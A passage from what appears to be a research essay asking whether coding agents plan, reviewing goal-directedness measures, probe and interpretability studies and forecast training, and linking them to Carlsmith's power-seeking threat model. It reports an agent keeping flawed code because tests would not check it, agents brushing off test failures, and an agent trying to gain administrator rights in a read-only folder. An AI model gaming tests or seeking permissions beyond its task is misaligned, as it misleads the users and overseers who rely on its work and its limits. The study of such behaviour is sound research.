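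The idea applies well to debugging, though. The FeatureArc agents that dismissed a test failure as predating their changes could almost certainly have checked this by running the test on the original code, but they rarely did, which suggests they had an ability they were not using. Applying the measure properly would require separately testing how well an agent localizes faults, writes tests and interprets results, then predicting how often it should repair a bug if it used all three abilities fully.

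An agent may score low because it lacks effort or because it cannot combine abilities that it has separately. A high score doesn't establish that the agent plans, since well-trained reflexes could earn a perfect one. The team also tests persistence by having a tower of blocks collapse while the agent is building it. Starting again rather than giving up counts as a sign of goal-directedness in this test, but in debugging the same behavior may be a retry that ignores evidence. Everitt and colleagues warn that a high number of repeated measurements may come from a model stuck in a loop, so repetition alone does not distinguish deliberate from habitual behavior.

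Rajcic and Søgaard aim their main criticism at an earlier measure, which counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that an observer can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing for some goal. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. They accept that adjusting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory fix some problems of this kind.

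It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse looking for cheese might want a particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A coding agent might aim to repair the program, to satisfy the hidden tests, or to finish with any passing test, and most successful runs are consistent with all three. An experiment can distinguish some of these goals by making them conflict. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept a flawed line because the tests would not check it, so its aim in that case is better described as passing the tests than as writing correct code.

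Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is less of a problem for Carlsmith's condition than for stricter definitions, because Carlsmith's condition requires only that treating the system as a planner gives good predictions.

### Evidence from inside the models

If an agent plans its edits, its internal activity might contain information about code it hasn't written yet. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, looked for such information in 22,714 runs by two open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They evaluated the code after every edit, then trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether the code passed the benchmark's tests. The probes reached an AUC of up to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

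Other probes predicted whether the code would pass some number of steps later. For the model Laguna-XS.2, the results were approximately as follows:

| Steps ahead | AUC on SWE-bench Verified | AUC on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far into an agent's future a probe can extract information from the model. They estimate it at about 25 steps, but caution that the model may not use this information.

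The results could also be explained without planning. The original code always fails the benchmark's tests, so every step before the first edit is labeled "incorrect". A probe could therefore beat chance just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. The median run contains only two edits, so the code 25 steps later is often the same as the current code. A model's activity may also reflect how hard the task is, which would help predict success at any distance. The weak signal at 50 steps fits this explanation better than it fits a detailed plan. Because the team collected up to ten runs per task, it could check whether the probes still predict which runs succeed when comparing runs of the same task at the same stage.

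Showing that a model uses information about the future requires changing that information. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, did this with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that wrote short Python programs. Models write text in small pieces called tokens. The team counted a model as planning for a later token if two conditions held:

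- An internal feature that represents the later token is active before the model writes it.
- Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token never appears.

In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for the "1" was active eight tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early, left out the instruction to sort by the second element and failed the test. On other tasks, and sometimes for neighboring tokens in the same program, the model improvised, and the feature affected only the next token.

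This is evidence of planning, but only over a few words of code. It doesn't show whether an agent runs a test at step 10 in order to choose an edit at step 20. The finding also may not hold for other models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, at a line break, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion carried information that could be used for planning, but didn't rely on it when writing the text that followed. This is a good reason to be cautious about probes that only read information.

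*ANTE* trained agents to make better forecasts before they act. After the first stage of training, a 32-billion-parameter model that made forecasts solved 46.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while a version trained on the same runs without forecasts solved 45.8%. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The forecasting version was also trained on whether each forecast came true. Its score rose to 57.2%, while the other version's rose to 51.0%.

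Writing forecasts hardly helped unless the model also learned from them. During this training, the share of correct forecasts about tests rose from 44% to 69%. The low starting figure suggests that the model was initially poor at predicting test results, which fits the claim that ordinary agents seldom look ahead. But the experiment doesn't show that they never look ahead, because an ordinary agent might make predictions without writing them down.

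The team also used the forecasts to choose actions. If the agent predicted a failure or had low confidence in its forecast, the system generated three alternative actions and carried out the one with the best forecast. Selecting an action by its predicted outcome is the core of Carlsmith's condition, but here the selection is made by a simple scoring rule, using forecasts only one action ahead. This method raised the solve rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 46.2% to 48.6%. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose only from 57.2% to 57.8%, which could be chance.

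### From one bug fix to wider aims

An agent that planned a single bug fix would meet Carlsmith's condition during that run, because planning within one assigned task is enough. But the user supplies the objective, which normally ends with the run, so the run is not evidence that the agent has aims of its own or keeps any aims between tasks.

Carlsmith's argument about risk requires two further properties. One is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or hacking. The other is strategic awareness, which means planning with a model of the world broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this property could work out, for instance, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo plans, but its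 model of the world covers only the game of Go. A coding agent's plans could be just as narrow, even if the underlying model can answer questions about power. The agent would be strategically aware only if it used those answers in its planning.

Some bug-fixing runs include behavior that resembles, on a small scale, the power-seeking that Carlsmith expects from sufficiently intelligent and strategic planners. In the read-only folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to gain administrator rights because they would have helped with its task. But this doesn't require strategic awareness, since programmers' ordinary habit of retrying a refused command with higher permissions would lead to the same attempt.

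Skill at a single fix may not extend to longer work. When the FeatureArc agents built software in several stages, they overlooked most of the errors carried over from earlier stages, and a long plan would be hard to carry out without noticing such errors. But bug-fixing benchmarks may fail to reveal an ability to plan, because many of their tasks require little planning. Agents can solve most SWE-bench Verified tasks without ever seeing a test result. A project in which an early shortcut makes a later stage harder would be a better test, particularly if the agent knew about the later stage from the start. An agent that avoided the shortcut only when it knew about the later stage would be choosing its early steps with that stage in mind.
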